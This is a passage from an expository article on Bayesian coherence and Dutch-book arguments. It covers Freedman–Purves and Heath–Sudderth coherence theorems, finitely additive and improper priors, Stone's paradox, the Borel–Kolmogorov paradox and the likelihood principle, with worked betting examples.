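The gambler wins only on average, not in every outcome as the bookmaker does in a sure-loss argument. Eaton and Freedman report that some people see the change from de Finetti's bets to these as a small variation, and others as "a major – and subversive – idea".

Repetition removes most of the difference in practice. Over 1,000 rounds, the gambler's expected winnings are at least $100, whatever hypotheses the master of ceremonies chooses, and their standard deviation is less than $16, so the gambler is almost certain to come out ahead.

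The two kinds of loss are logically different because the Freedman–Purves game excludes bets on the data. Suppose the bookie also accepts bets on the toss before it happens, at the model's chances. The gambler makes one side bet that stands only if A is true. He pays 20 cents if the coin lands 1 and receives 80 cents if it lands 0. Given A, the bet's expected value is 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0, so anyone who accepts the model should think it fair. He makes another side bet that stands only if B is true, in which he receives 70 cents if the coin lands 1 and pays 30 cents if it lands 0. This bet is also fair.

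| Truth | Gambler's gain on the ticket | Gain on the side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, x = 1 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| A, x = 0 | −0.60 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| B, x = 1 | −0.60 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| B, x = 0 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

The bookie's expected loss is now a sure loss, even though he never stated a prior. The same construction works for any incoherent odds, because the gambler can use fair bets on the data to exchange his uncertain gain at each θ for its average. Expected-loss incoherence is therefore as serious as a sure loss for someone who would bet on the data at the model's chances.

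It is less serious for someone who doubts the model. If the coin were fair under both hypotheses, the gambler's system would lose 10 cents a round on average, and the bookie would have no reason to regret her prices. The game assumes that both players accept the model, so it tests only the bookie's opinions about the parameter. Eaton and Freedman raise the more general doubt that few statisticians place bets when they analyse data and few bookies operate under such rules.

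The gambler also needs to know the bookie's prices for results that did not occur. A price of 0.6 after a 1 is harmless if she would have posted about 0.14 after a 0, and a price of 0.4 after a 0 is harmless if she would have posted about 0.86 after a 1. After a single toss he knows only one of her prices, so he can't tell whether her price for A is too low or too high. Expected-loss coherence is thus a property of the whole rule, and a single reported posterior almost never violates it.

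### The theorem

For finite sets, Freedman and Purves proved that the posted odds are coherent if and only if they are the posterior of some prior. The coin shows why. Any bet gives the gambler a pair of expected gains, one under A and one under B. At a price of 0.6, a ticket on A after a 1 gives him 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 under A and −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18 under B. At a price of 0.4, a ticket on A after a 0 gives him 0.12 and −0.28. If we plot the gain under A against the gain under B, these pairs are arrows that point in different directions, so the gambler can reach any point by buying and selling suitable numbers of tickets, including points where both gains are positive.

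Now suppose the bookie posts the Bayesian prices 8/11 and 2/9, which come from a prior of 1/2. The arrows are (0.218, −0.218) and (0.156, −0.156), which lie on one line. However the gambler bets, his expected gain under one hypothesis equals his expected loss under the other. The average of his expected gains under the two hypotheses, weighted by the prior probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, is therefore always zero, so they cannot both be positive.

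For prices strictly between 0 and 1, the arrows lie on one line exactly when the odds on A after a 1 are 28/3 (about 9.33) times the odds after a 0. Every Bayesian's odds have this ratio. The prices 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to odds of 3/2 and 2/3, whose ratio is only 2.25. A bookie whose ratio is above 28/3 is also incoherent, and the gambler beats her by reversing his trades.

Heath and Sudderth proved the general version, in which the parameter and the data may take infinitely many values. If the prices posted after each x form a probability distribution, they are coherent if and only if they are the posterior of some finitely additive prior. If the prices posted after some x don't form a probability distribution, the gambler can force a sure loss whenever that x is observed.

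One half of the proof shows that if the prices are the posterior of a prior π, no betting system gives the gambler an expected gain E(θ) of at least some ε > 0 at every θ. For any betting system, the average of E(θ) over π is the gambler's average gain when the master of ceremonies draws θ from π. We can also compute this average by fixing x first. For each x, the price of a ticket equals its posterior expected value, so the average gain given x is zero, and the overall average is therefore zero. But if E(θ) were at least ε at every θ, its average would be at least ε.

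For the other half, suppose that the prices are coherent and that nobody has mentioned a prior. The proof constructs one.

1. Collect every function E(θ) that the gambler can produce by some finite combination of bets. Call this collection G. He can add bets together, multiply them by any number and switch sides, so G contains all sums and all positive and negative multiples of its members.
2. Collect every bounded function of θ that is at least some positive amount everywhere. Call this collection P. Coherence means that G and P have no member in common.
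3. Both collections are convex, meaning that a mixture of two members is also a member. By the separating-hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can be placed between two such collections if they don't overlap and one of them has an interior, as P does. The boundary corresponds to a function L that assigns a number to each function of θ, respects addition and multiplication by constants, and is never larger on G than on P.
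4. L must equal zero on all of G. If some bet had a value other than zero, large multiples of it would have values as high as one likes, and these would exceed the values on P.
5. L is therefore never negative on P. After rescaling, L gives the constant function 1 the value 1. A function with these properties is an average over θ, with weights that form a probability distribution, and this distribution is the prior π.
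6. The average of E(θ) under π is thus zero for every bet. Consider a bet of one ticket on a single value θ₀, placed only after a particular result x₀. When the sets are finite, setting its average to zero gives π(θ₀) × f(x₀; θ₀) = q(x₀, θ₀) × m(x₀), where m(x₀) is the marginal probability of x₀. This is Bayes' rule.

In the coin example, the boundary is the line through the two Bayesian arrows, and the prior is the direction perpendicular to it. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* lists many authors who had already used the separating-hyperplane theorem to study coherence, including Cornfield, Freedman and Purves, and Heath and Sudderth.

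The general theorem needs finitely additive priors because, when θ can take infinitely many values, step 5 of the proof guarantees only that the weights add up over finitely many exclusive sets. The theorem does not provide a posterior for every prior, and *Coherent inference from improper priors and from finitely additive priors* gives an example of a prior that has none.

Quiring had approached infinite sets differently. He found that a straightforward extension of the finite definition of coherence was too weak to imply that the odds are Bayesian, so he used a stricter definition. The priors he obtained could be improper. He also showed that, for finite sets, the result still holds if the bookie must post odds on only one event after each x. That requirement is closer to the position of the analyst who reports a single range.

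### How strict the definition is

Coherence in this sense permits some strange odds. Suppose the bets are on the hypothesis H that the coin always lands 1, instead of on A. The bookie prices H at $1 after a 1 and at 90 cents after a 0, although a 0 proves that H is false. After a 0, the gambler can sell her a worthless ticket for 90 cents. But if H is true, the coin never lands 0, and after a 1 he can only buy or sell for $1 a ticket that pays $1. His expected gain under H can't be positive, so no system gives him a positive expected gain at every parameter value. She is therefore coherent, and the prior provided by the theorem gives H probability 1. Under that prior a 0 has probability zero, so Bayes' formula does not determine a posterior after a 0.

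Cornfield's stricter definition, which Quiring calls "strict coherence", rules this out. It allows no betting system whose expected gain is never negative and is positive for at least one parameter value. Selling the worthless ticket is such a system, with an expected gain of 0 under H and 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 under B. For finite sets and finite odds, Quiring uses a theorem from linear programming to show that strict coherence holds exactly when the odds come from a prior that gives every parameter value positive probability. Under the weaker condition, the prior may give some values zero probability.

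Heath and Sudderth mention other possible changes, such as allowing infinitely many bets or dropping the requirement that the gain be uniformly positive. Whether "coherent if and only if Bayesian" is true therefore depends on matching the definition of coherence with a class of priors, and a stricter definition goes with a narrower class.

### A prior that nobody need have held

The theorem derives a prior from the odds. In the coin example, you can find the prior odds on A by dividing the odds after a 1 by 8/3, or the odds after a 0 by 2/7. The two answers agree if the odds are coherent. Her prices of 0.6 and 0.4 give different answers, since her price after a 1 implies a prior of 0.36 for A and her price after a 0 implies 0.70. She behaves as if she chose her prior after seeing the toss, in a direction that cancels most of the evidence.

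The game doesn't require the inferred prior to match what the analyst believed beforehand. She may have chosen a prior because it made the calculation easy, or copied one from a textbook, without believing it. If the prior is proper, the gambler still can't exploit her posteriors.

So the theorem supports the popular summary only in the looser sense of "Bayesian", in which some prior or other would produce the posteriors. But it also applies to people whom the arguments for planning to condition don't cover. Even if someone has no prior opinion, or refuses to disclose one, a gambler who knows the model can expect to profit from them unless their posted odds fit together across possible results.

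### Decision rules

Many statisticians would rather not post odds on a parameter, but nearly all choose between procedures. Heath and Sudderth proved a companion theorem about procedures that doesn't involve betting. A decision rule specifies an action for each possible x. A loss function measures how bad each action is for each value of θ, and the risk of a rule at θ is its expected loss when θ is true. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk that is at least as low at every θ and lower at some θ. It is extended admissible if, for every ε > 0, no other rule has a risk that is lower by at least ε at every θ. A rule is Bayes for a prior if no other rule has a lower average risk under that prior.

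Heath and Sudderth proved that every Bayes rule is extended admissible. Conversely, if the loss function is bounded and the class of available rules is convex, every extended admissible rule is Bayes for some finitely additive prior. The class is convex if the statistician can also choose between any two of its rules at random, with any probabilities.

Suppose that the observer must guess A or B after the toss and loses 1 if she guesses wrong. If she guesses A after a 1 and B after a 0, her risk is 0.2 under A and 0.3 under B. The opposite rule has risks of 0.8 and 0.7, and ignoring the toss and guessing at random has a risk of 0.5 under both hypotheses. Both of these rules are worse than the first under A and under B, so neither is Bayes for any prior. The first rule is Bayes for every prior that gives A a probability between 3/11 and 7/9. We can therefore infer much less about her prior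 from her guesses than from posted odds, which determine it exactly.

The proof reuses the separation argument. It starts with an extended admissible rule and subtracts that rule's risk from the risk of every other rule. No mixture of these differences can be below zero by a fixed amount everywhere, because the same mixture of rules is also available and would be uniformly better than the original rule. By the separating-hyperplane theorem, there is then a prior under which every difference has an average of zero or more, so the original rule is Bayes for that prior. With bets, the gambler could switch sides, which forced the averages to be exactly zero. A decision maker can't reverse the comparison between two rules, so she gets only an inequality, but the definition of a Bayes rule requires nothing more.

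A problem with no toss shows why convexity is needed. The observer may guess A, guess B, or abstain at a loss of 0.6. Neither guess is uniformly better than abstaining, because a wrong guess has a loss of 1. Yet abstaining is not optimal under any prior, since guessing the more probable hypothesis has an expected loss of at most 0.5. Once she can also guess by flipping a fair coin, which has an expected loss of 0.5 under either hypothesis, abstaining is uniformly worse and the theorem holds again.

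Extended admissibility is weaker than admissibility, just as Heath and Sudderth's coherence is weaker than Cornfield's. In the example of the coin that may always land 1, the rule "always guess H" has risk 0 under H and 1 under B, while guessing H only after a 1 has risk 0 under H and 0.3 under B. "Always guess H" is therefore inadmissible. It is still extended admissible because no rule has lower risk under H, and it is Bayes for a prior that is certain of H.

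Later authors have removed some of the theorem's conditions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, assume only that the loss function is bounded below, so the loss from a mistake may be infinite. They allow both priors and the randomisation between rules to be finitely additive, and prove that every admissible rule is then Bayes. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) replaces finitely additive priors with priors from nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that includes infinitely small numbers. The extended admissible rules are then those whose average risk, under some such prior, is within an infinitely small amount of the best possible.

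The first part of the theorem, that every Bayes rule is extended admissible, already has consequences for ordinary practice. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, examine the habit of testing hypotheses at the 5% level however precise the data are. They consider one observation from a normal distribution whose mean is either 0 or 1, and use the most powerful test that wrongly rejects a mean of 0 with probability 5%. They treat a preference between two tests as a bet on the mean.

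When the standard deviation is 1, moving from the 10% level to the 5% level lowers the error probability by 0.05 if the mean is 0 and raises it by about 0.13 if the mean is 1. A statistician who counts both errors as equally bad should prefer the 5% test only if her probability for a mean of 0 is at least 0.72. When the standard deviation is 2, moving from the 1% level to the 5% level raises the error probability by 0.04 if the mean is 0 and lowers it by about 0.09 if the mean is 1. She should then prefer the 5% test only if that probability is at most 0.70, which contradicts the first requirement.

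Suppose she runs seven separate tests on the same unknown mean, three with a standard deviation of 1 and four with a standard deviation of 2. She could use the 10% level for the three precise tests and the 1% level for the four imprecise ones.

| Expected number of errors in seven tests | All at 5% | Three at 10%, four at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| If the mean is 0 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
| If the mean is 1 | 5.717 | 5.697 |

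The mixed levels give fewer errors on average whichever mean is true. The improvement is tiny, but it shows that no prior justifies using 5% throughout. Each 5% test alone is a Bayes rule, but the prior probability that the mean is 0 must be about 0.76 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.67 when it is 2. A statistician who always uses the 5% level therefore acts as if her opinion about the mean depended on how precisely she was about to measure it.

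## Infinite parameter spaces, improper priors and finite additivity

With finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, coherent posted odds always come from an ordinary prior. When the parameter or the data can take infinitely many values, Heath and Sudderth's theorem guarantees only a finitely additive prior. Bayesian updating also no longer guarantees coherence. A person with a finitely additive prior may face a sure loss even if she plans to condition on it, and an analyst who puts an improper prior into Bayes' formula may post odds that a gambler can beat at every parameter value.

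### Adding up infinitely many probabilities

Ordinary probability theory requires countable additivity, which means that if events are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite sequence of events. Finite additivity requires this only for finitely many events. The difference matters when picking a positive integer at random without favouring any. No countably additive probability allows this, because the total would be infinite if every integer had the same positive probability and 0 if every integer had probability 0. A finitely additive probability can give each integer probability 0 and the whole set probability 1.

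De Finetti accepted such probabilities. Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms made countable additivity standard, conceded that "it is almost impossible to elucidate" what it means in experience. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a finitely additive probability on an endless series of trials, under which an event has probability 0 on each trial but probability 1 of happening eventually. This probability agrees with a countably additive one under which the event never happens on every question that finitely many trials can settle, so no finite amount of data could favour one over the other.

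Finitely additive probabilities are also hard to specify uniquely. *Improper versus finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2021) considers uniform distributions on larger and larger finite sets of integers. In the limit, the even numbers have probability 1/2 if the sets are 0 to n, but probability 1 if the sets take in even numbers much faster than odd ones, although every integer is eventually included. Both limits give each integer probability 0.

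### A coin and a whole number

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and then picks a positive integer N. After heads, she picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. After tails, she picks from all the positive integers, favouring none, so each has probability 0. She then tells the observer the number but not the result of the toss.

The probability of heads together with N = n is 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ, and the probability of tails together with N = n is 0. The probability of heads given N = n is therefore 1 for every n. The observer now gives heads probability 1/2, but she knows that any number she hears will make her certain of heads.

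De Finetti called this non-conglomerability. A probability is conglomerable over a list of exclusive possibilities if the probability of every event lies between the lowest and highest of its probabilities conditional on those possibilities. Ordinary probabilities always have this property, because the unconditional probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones. In the example, the weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2, and the other half of the probability is not assigned to any particular number.

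A bookmaker can exploit this. He buys a one-dollar bet on heads from the observer for 50 cents, her current fair price. After she hears the number, he sells the bet back to her for 90 cents, which is below her new fair price. She loses 40 cents whatever the coin and the number are. In 1983, Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish drew attention to this conflict between finite additivity and avoiding a Dutch book.

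Only two trades take place, but to arrange them in advance the bookmaker needs a separate called-off bet for every possible number. Each called-off bet has a positive expected value to the observer, and these values add up to 5 cents. Yet the whole package, including the first trade, has an expected value of minus 40 cents. No finite selection of the bets guarantees a loss, since N might be a number the selection leaves out. A defender of finite additivity can therefore reply that a person should accept any finite number of fair bets but need not accept infinitely many.

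If she does accept them, no updating plan can protect her. If she plans to be less than certain of heads after hearing some number n, the Lewis–Teller strategy produces a sure loss with finitely many bets, because n has positive probability. If she plans to be certain of heads after every number, she loses the 40 cents. She can't meet the requirement, identified in *Coherent Predictions are Strategic*, that the odds she posts now be the average of the odds she will post later, weighted by her present probabilities for what she will observe.

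The same example shows why some finitely additive priors have no posterior. Let the parameter be the result of the coin together with N, and let the data be N itself. The model is then ordinary, and only the prior is unusual. Any posterior would have to give heads probability 1 after every value of N, but that probability would also have to average to 1/2, which is impossible. This does not contradict Heath and Sudderth's theorem, which does not guarantee a posterior for every prior.

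Non-conglomerability also arises outside contrived priors. *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors*, a set of lecture notes, states a theorem that every probability that is finitely but not countably additive is non-conglomerable for some event and some infinite list of possibilities. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) mentions Bruce Hill's forecasting rule, which treats the next observation as equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between earlier ones. That rule is finitely additive and can fail to be conglomerable.

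Whether the observer counts as coherent thus depends on how many bets the definition allows. In *De Finetti's Coherence and Statistical Inference*, Regazzini (1987) developed a definition of coherent inference from de Finetti's theory of conditional probability and compared it with that of Heath, Lane and Sudderth. Her opinions about the coin and the number are coherent under de Finetti's approach, which involves only finitely many bets at a time, but not under Lane and Sudderth's, in which a gambler can choose a bet for every possible observation.

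### A flat prior that works

Most statisticians meet these problems through improper priors. *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors* gives an example with two Poisson counts, X and Y, whose means are θ and λθ. The prior for θ is a gamma distribution, and the prior for λ is flat over all positive numbers. Before any data are observed, the probability that X = 2 is 3/16. Once Y is known, Bayes' formula gives 1/8, whatever the value of Y.

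Some improper priors don't have these effects. Suppose again that x is a single observation from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. A flat prior, which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length, leads to a normal posterior with mean x and variance 1. Heath and Sudderth proved that this posterior is coherent, because it is also the posterior of a finitely additive prior that is translation-invariant (shifting a set along the line doesn't change its probability).

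A uniform prior on the interval from −M to M shows why no gambler can beat these odds. This prior is proper, and its posterior is almost exactly normal with mean x and variance 1 unless x lies within a few units of an endpoint. If M is 1,000, only 0.5% of the prior probability lies within 5 units of an endpoint. When θ is drawn from this prior, a gambler who bets against the flat-prior odds has an average gain close to zero, and it gets closer to zero as M grows. So the gambler's expected gain can't be at least some fixed positive amount at every θ.

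The argument works because the ends of a long interval are a tiny part of it. Heath and Sudderth's general theorem uses the same idea for groups of transformations. A group is amenable if it contains sets that hardly change when shifted, because their edges are negligible compared with their size. Shifts of the line form an amenable group, and so do changes of location and scale together. Heath and Sudderth used the second group to prove that the usual posterior for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance is coherent. In that posterior, the mean has a Student t distribution.

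Coherence of this kind does not guarantee good estimates. When three or more unknown means each have one normal observation, the flat-prior posterior is still coherent, but Charles Stein proved in 1956 that its mean, the vector of observations, is inadmissible under squared error.

The flat prior and the invariant finitely additive prior are different objects. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2021) consider sequences of proper priors whose probability drifts off to infinity. From any such sequence they can construct another that has the same finitely additive limits but converges to any chosen improper prior. In their account, an improper prior describes relative weights within the parameter space, while the finitely additive limit describes how the probability escapes from it. The two give the same posterior in the normal example, but such agreement has to be proved for each model.

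### Flat priors that a gambler can beat

Heath and Sudderth give a simple example in which the agreement fails. The parameter θ is a positive number, and x is uniformly distributed between θ/2 and 3θ/2. Since θ is the midpoint of this range, x is at least θ with probability 1/2, whatever θ is. The flat prior gives a posterior density proportional to 1/θ on the interval from 2x/3 to 2x. Under this posterior, the probability that θ is at most x is log(3/2)/log 3, or about 0.37, for every x. The gambler pays 37 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if θ is at most x. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so the gambler gains an average of about 13 cents a round at every θ.

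The flat prior also leads to worse estimates at every parameter value. Suppose the loss from an estimate a is the error |θ − a| divided by a. The best estimate under the flat-prior posterior is 4x/3, which has an expected loss of about 0.284, while the estimate 2x/√3 has an expected loss of about 0.268, whatever θ is.

The prior 1/θ removes the conflict. It is also improper, but it gives the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 20 the same weight, which suits a model where θ only sets the scale. The resulting posterior probability that θ is at most x is exactly 1/2.

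Mervyn Stone gave a more dramatic example in 1976. Druilhet (2017), in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, describes it with a four-sided die whose faces carry the letters a and b and their inverses, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone tosses the die many times and writes down the letters in order, erasing a letter and its inverse whenever they end up next to each other. The remaining string is the parameter θ. They then toss the die once more and apply the same rule, which gives a new string x. The statistician sees x but not θ.

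If θ is not empty, the last toss cancels the final letter of θ with probability 1/4 and otherwise lengthens the string. If θ is empty, nothing can cancel. So the probability of no cancellation is at least 3/4 for every θ.

Suppose the statistician sees the string ab. The hidden string may have been a, with b as the last toss. Otherwise it was one letter longer than ab, and the last toss erased its final letter. That letter can't have been b⁻¹, which would already have cancelled the b, so the hidden string was aba, aba⁻¹ or abb. Each of the four candidates gives the observation probability 1/4, so under a flat prior each has posterior probability 1/4. Only the first involves no cancellation, so the posterior probability of no cancellation is 1/4. The same is true for every non-empty x, and if x is empty the probability is 0.

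The gambler buys a ticket on "no cancellation" for at most 25 cents after every x. The ticket is worth at least 75 cents on average at every θ, so he gains at least 50 cents a round on average.

Druilhet traces the conflict to the number of strings, which triples with each extra letter, from 4 strings of length 1 to 12 of length 2 and 36 of length 3. A flat prior over strings therefore gives nine times as much weight to strings one letter longer than x as to strings one letter shorter. The tosses alone give odds of 3 to 1 against cancellation, but the prior multiplies the odds of cancellation by nine, which leaves odds of 3 to 1 for it. If the prior instead gives every length the same total weight, split equally among the strings of that length, the posterior probability of no cancellation is 3/4 for every x of two or more letters. This prior is improper too, so infinite mass alone doesn't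 explain the paradox.

The argument that worked for the normal mean fails here, as a proper prior shows. Let the prior be uniform over all strings of at most M letters, for some large M. The posterior probability of "no cancellation" is then 1 if x has M or M + 1 letters, and 1/4 if x is shorter but not empty. A gambler who buys the ticket at these prices has the following expected gains.

| Length of θ | Share of the prior | Gambler's expected gain |
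|---|---|---|
| At most M − 2 | about 1/9 | at least 50 cents |
| M − 1 | about 2/9 | −6.25 cents |
| M | about 2/3 | −6.25 cents |

The average gain is zero, as it must be with a proper prior. But eight-ninths of the prior is on strings of the two greatest lengths, and this share does not shrink as M grows. The strings form a non-amenable group.

Druilhet warns that a proper prior can have the same problem in practice. A statistician who doubts that θ has more than a few hundred thousand letters might set M at several million to be safe. Her prior is proper, and no gambler can expect to profit at every θ. But at every θ she considers realistic, a gambler expects to gain 50 cents a round, as he would against the flat prior.

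Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved in 2026 that no proper prior can yield a posterior close to a strongly inconsistent one. Stone's example shows why. Under any proper prior, the posterior probability of no cancellation, averaged over the data, equals the probability of no cancellation given θ, averaged over the prior. That average is at least 3/4, but the flat prior's posterior never gives the event a probability above 1/4. The two posterior probabilities therefore differ by at least 1/2 on average.

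It follows that "permissible" priors, which James Berger and colleagues defined in 2009, cannot be strongly inconsistent. An improper prior is permissible if the posteriors from some sequence of its truncated versions approach its own posterior on average over the data, not just for each fixed x. But Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that even a permissible prior can have what they define as a weak inconsistency, in which posterior and sampling expectations remain strictly separated.

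### Bets against a recommended prior

Eaton and Freedman found that the problem with Stone's artificial-looking strings also affects a prior that Harold Jeffreys recommended and many textbooks adopted. The prior is for the unknown covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances) of several normally distributed quantities with known means. Statisticians call such priors "objective" because they come from a formal rule rather than the analyst's opinions.

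Suppose we record the height and weight of three people as deviations from known averages, and a ticket pays $1 if the square of the next person's height deviation is no greater than the sum of the first three people's squared height deviations. Eaton and Freedman's formulas give this event a probability of 0.818 under the model, whatever the covariance matrix. The forecast from the Jeffreys prior gives it a probability of 0.707, whatever the data. A gambler who buys the ticket for 70.7 cents therefore gains about 11 cents on average.

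With height alone, the Jeffreys prior gives the right answer, 0.818. Recording weight as well lowers the analyst's probability for a claim that concerns only height. Eaton and Freedman relate this to the fact that the linear transformations of two or more quantities form a group that is not amenable. Citing work by Eaton and Sudderth, they report that in such cases every forecast that respects the symmetry of the problem may be open to a Dutch book.

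Even when the group is amenable, a gambler can sometimes gain on average by choosing when to bet. Suppose two observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. Under the usual improper prior, the posterior probability that the mean lies between them is 1/2, whatever their values. In 1963 Robert Buehler and A. P. Feddersen considered only pairs whose sum is at most 1.5 times their difference, both in absolute value. For such pairs, the probability that the mean lies between the observations is more than 0.518 at every parameter value. A gambler who bets on this at even money, and only for these pairs, therefore has a positive expected gain whatever the mean and standard deviation.

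Yet Heath and Sudderth proved that this posterior is coherent. The results are compatible because the selected pairs become rarer as the mean grows relative to the standard deviation, so the gambler's expected gain can be arbitrarily close to zero. Their definition of coherence allows such gains.

### Conditions that restore ordinary priors

Lane and Sudderth (1983), in *Coherent and Continuous Inference*, found conditions under which a coherent inference must be the posterior of a proper, countably additive prior. A review of the paper lists the conditions. The parameter space and the data space must be separable metric spaces, such as the real line or any finite or countable set with the usual distances. At least one of them must be compact, as a closed interval of finite length is. The model's distributions must be countably additive and change continuously with the parameter, and the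 posterior distributions must be countably additive and change continuously with the data.

A small example suggests why these conditions help. Suppose θ lies in [0, 1], and a finitely additive prior gives probability 1 to the interval (0, ε) for every ε > 0. This prior isn't countably additive. But it gives every continuous function of θ the same average as an ordinary prior that puts all its probability on θ = 0, so the ordinary prior can replace it in calculations with continuous functions. If θ can be any real number, a finitely additive prior can instead put probability beyond every finite bound, and then no real number can play the role that 0 plays here.

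Real measurements often satisfy the compactness condition, because an instrument with a limited scale and finite precision can show only finitely many readings. The flat prior for a normal mean is then no longer well behaved. If the instrument shows its highest reading for every value above some limit, the probability of that reading approaches 1 as θ grows, so Bayes' formula with a flat prior gives a posterior with infinite mass when that reading is observed.

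*Coherent Statistical Inference and Bayes Theorem* (Berti, Regazzini and Rigo, 1991) gives conditions under which an extension of Bayes' theorem for finitely many alternatives yields a coherent inference. With further assumptions, the inference is also coherent in Heath, Lane and Sudderth's sense. *Coherent Inferences and Improper Priors* (Berti and Rigo, 1994) examines the posteriors of improper priors under both definitions of coherence, using finitely additive priors that give probability 0 to every set that has finite mass under the improper prior.

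Brunk (1991), in *Fully Coherent Inference*, allowed priors with infinite mass. If an inference is a posterior of such a prior and satisfies a compatibility condition, then any betting strategy whose expected payoff is never negative has an expected payoff of zero almost everywhere under the prior. This condition is stricter than Heath and Sudderth's coherence, which allows expected payoffs that are positive everywhere but not bounded away from zero. In the other direction, Brunk showed that if the model and the inference are suitably continuous, a weaker form of coherence implies that the inference is based on a posterior.

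### Data with probability zero

Continuous data raise a separate difficulty because any exact value has probability zero, so the definition P(H and D)/P(D) gives 0/0. The betting argument for conditioning also fails at a single value, because the observer's sure loss was the error in her plan multiplied by the probability of the observation, which is now zero.

In the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, a conditional probability depends on how we approximate the event we condition on. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, imagines a point chosen uniformly at random on the surface of a spherical Earth. He asks how probable it is that the point is closer to the equator than to a pole, given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. If we replace the circle with a thin strip of constant width and let the width shrink, the answer tends to 1/2. If we use thin wedges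 between meridians, which are widest at the equator, the answer is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Both sequences shrink to the same circle, and the description of the problem gives no reason to prefer either.

Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, reply to critics who think the paradox undermines Bayes' rule for continuous data. They point out that the statistician conditions on a random variable, not on an isolated event of probability zero. Once she has declared which quantity she will measure, it is natural to approximate the observation by narrow intervals around the observed value. On the sphere, measuring longitude gives 0.707, and measuring distance from the plane of the circle gives 1/2.

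This fixes the posterior only as a whole family, with one distribution for each possible value of the data y. In one of their examples, y is a waiting time with an unknown rate θ, and the posterior for θ is a gamma distribution that depends on y. She could replace the posterior at y = 42 with any other distribution and still have a valid version of the conditional density. A gambler couldn't exploit this, since he would profit only if y were exactly 42, which has probability zero at every θ. Coherence therefore constrains her posteriors over sets of data with positive probability, but not at any single value of y.

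Recent work has not produced a general rule for conditioning on the bare event. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) emphasises that the limits obtained from shrinking events depend on the events chosen and do not define a conditional distribution. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) agrees that probability theory alone leaves the answer ambiguous, and proposes an additional principle, maximum entropy, to select the least committal distribution.

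Symmetry can't always settle the choice either. Myrvold asks for the probability that a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 exceeds 1/2, given that it is rational. Symmetry under shifts by rational distances suggests 1/2, but it also requires each rational number to have conditional probability 0. Because there are only countably many rational numbers, the conditional probability cannot be countably additive, even though the original distribution was. Myrvold would rather leave most such probabilities undefined. He thinks likelihood functions can still serve as auxiliary functions for calculating the probabilities of events with positive probability.

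## The likelihood principle and how far coherence implies it

The arguments so far compare beliefs across the possible results of a single experiment. People often expect coherence to also settle whether the same results can support different conclusions when they come from different experiments. Bayes' rule suggests that they cannot, because the experiment enters the formula only through the likelihood of the observed data. The likelihood principle requires all inference, Bayesian or not, to treat data with proportional likelihood functions as carrying the same information about the parameter, whatever the experiment.

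### Seven successes and three failures

Wolpert works through a standard example in *Statistical Inference*. Independent trials each succeed with unknown probability θ. One experimenter runs exactly ten trials, and another continues until the third failure. Both get seven successes and three failures. In the fixed design, these results can occur in 120 orders, so the likelihood is 120 θ⁷(1 − θ)³. In the sequential design, the last trial must be a failure, which leaves 36 orders and a likelihood of 36 θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The first likelihood is 10/3 times the second at every θ.

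Both experimenters test the hypothesis that θ = 1/2 against the alternative that θ is larger. Each reports a p-value, the probability under the hypothesis of a result at least as favourable to the alternative as the one observed. With ten fixed trials, the probability of seven or more successes is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1024, or about 0.172. In the sequential design, seven or more successes come before the third failure exactly when the first nine trials contain at most two failures, which has probability (1 + 9 + 36)/512, or about 0.090. Only the second experimenter rejects the hypothesis at the 10% level. Someone with a uniform prior reaches the same posterior in both cases, with mean 2/3 and a probability of 0.113 that θ is at most 1/2.

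Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, describes two scientists who watch the same student run the same trials and tell her to stop at the same moment. They report different p-values because one had planned a fixed number of trials and the other had planned to continue until the third failure. Berger objects that the scientists' plans had no effect on the data.

A researcher can keep sampling until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and then announce significance at the 5% level. If she samples long enough, she is certain to reject the hypothesis that the mean is zero, even if it is true. Under the likelihood principle, her stopping rule is irrelevant. Birnbaum, who did most to establish the principle, later rejected it because it allows interpretations that "can be seriously misleading with high probability".

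Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, apply the principle only when the parameter is the same unknown quantity in both experiments, the model is fully specified, and the choice of experiment is not itself informative. The principle still allows one experiment to be more worth running than another. In one of their examples, a test has error probabilities of 0.10 and 0.09 in one experiment and 0.74 and 0.026 in another, yet each possible result has the same likelihood ratio in both. The first experiment is better to run, but under the principle a given result provides the same evidence whichever experiment produced it.

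### Birnbaum's theorem

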